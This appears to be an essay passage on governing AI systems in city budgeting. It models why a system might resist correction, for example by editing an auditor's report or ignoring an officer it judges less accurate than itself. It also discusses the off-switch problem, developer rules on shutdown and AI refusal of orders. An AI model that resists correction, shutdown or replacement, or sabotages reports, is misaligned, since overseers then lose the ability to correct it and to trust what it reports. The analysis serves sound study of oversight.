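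The system in the city that divides $100 million between homes, rent help and repairs gives them the same weights as the public does, so it spends 50, 30 and 20 percent on them. Voters then elect a council that wants 20, 30 and 50. By the system's weights, the new division is as bad as wasting 24 percent of every future budget. If the system cared only about those weights, it would have a reason to oppose the public whose preferences it had matched, and it would be willing to spend up to $24 million a year to prevent the change.

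A slightly misaligned system has only a small reason to resist correction. For the system that is $5 million off, correction would count as a loss of about half a percent, or $500,000 a year. Few officials would risk their jobs for a difference like that. But half a percent is enough reason for the system to edit one line in a report to the auditors if it loses nothing by doing so.

Even unchanging and perfect aims don't solve the problem. Suppose a system's plans are right with probability p. A right plan gains 10 for the public and a wrong one loses 10. An officer can block any plan, but she misjudges a share e of them. The average results are:

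- 10p − 10(1 − p) if the system ignores her;
- 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e if it lets her decide.

Obeying the officer yields more than ignoring her only when she makes fewer mistakes than the system (e < 1 − p). If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time and she is wrong 10 percent of the time, ignoring her yields 9 and obeying her yields 8.5. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) similarly finds that a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, but that this reason weakens as people make more mistakes.

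If an AI system does better than officials, the comparison that supports using it also weakens the case for letting them correct it. But the system estimates p itself, and one that an update has just broken may still estimate that it is right 95 percent of the time. From the outside, it looks much like a system that really is right that often. The city therefore needs a system that will stop when told to, even if its own estimate is that stopping is a mistake.

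Developers have begun to write rules meant to keep AI systems under human control. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, and generally ranks this above the model's other ethical values. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. Claude may object openly or decline to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or escape monitoring to get its way. If those entitled to instruct Claude disagree about such oversight, Anthropic's official processes decide, so Anthropic could overrule a city that uses Claude.

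Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 takes a similar position. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code would require Microsoft's models to let people shut them down, and to leave a task unfinished if finishing it meant getting around a rule. Microsoft had not yet trained a model on the draft.

Written rules do not guarantee reliable behaviour, and some models worked around their restrictions during 2026. An agency can at least test a system directly. It can tell the system to stop halfway through a batch of files, or that a different model will replace it next week, and see whether its work changes. Passing such a test would have the same limits as an official passing a bribery test.

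### Officials who refuse

An AI system that carries out every instruction would also carry out a corrupt minister's, whereas officials sometimes refuse. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, and the next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals didn't save the prosecutor's job, but they showed the country that something was wrong. Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor and resigned within ten months.

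A leader who needs many people to carry out an order risks refusal from each of them. Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officials, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If 20 copies of one AI system replace the officials and all respond alike, the chance is 90 percent.

Real officials don't decide independently, because they have the same boss and fear losing their pensions. A Pentagon official told Air Force Times that staff were complying with the order against Claude because "no one wants to end their career over this". The Slaughter decision will make refusal riskier for many senior US agency officials. So 12 percent is too low, but even when staff are afraid, some may talk to a journalist.

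AI systems can also refuse to cooperate. Anthropic's constitution says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation, and it asks Claude to see itself as one of those many hands. If a model reliably refused, it would refuse in every office that used it, and nobody could get around the refusal by bribing one copy.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests a limit to that protection. Anthropic set two limits on the military's use of its AI. The military held that it should be free to use AI for any lawful purpose, and the government found other suppliers. Dismissing thousands of analysts for the same refusal would have been slower and far more conspicuous. Whether or not the military was right, a leader who can choose between suppliers can choose the one whose model refuses least.

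Defenders of automation can reply that officials also obstruct orders they have no right to obstruct. Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the removal of Claude because they were still building things with it. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the dispute would end before the deadline. These people resisted because they liked the software and thought the order was stupid, not because they were protecting anyone's rights.

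Elected councils often face officers who delay decisions they dislike. If Seattle's council voted to move money from new homes to rent help, officers who preferred building could ask for another study, lose a form or wait for the next election. An AI system could make the change the same afternoon. Voters who had just backed the change at the ballot box would reasonably count this in the system's favour and see the officers' delay as agency loss.

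A city might be able to keep most of the benefit of letting an AI system refuse orders while avoiding most of the obstruction. Richardson refused publicly and gave up his job, unlike the officials who quietly delayed orders and kept theirs. A city could require its system to either carry out an order or refuse it openly, with a reason, and send every refusal to an auditor whom the mayor can't dismiss. But somebody still has to decide which orders the system should refuse. If the mayor can change that list or switch suppliers without anyone else's approval, the mayor can remove the protection whenever it blocks an order.
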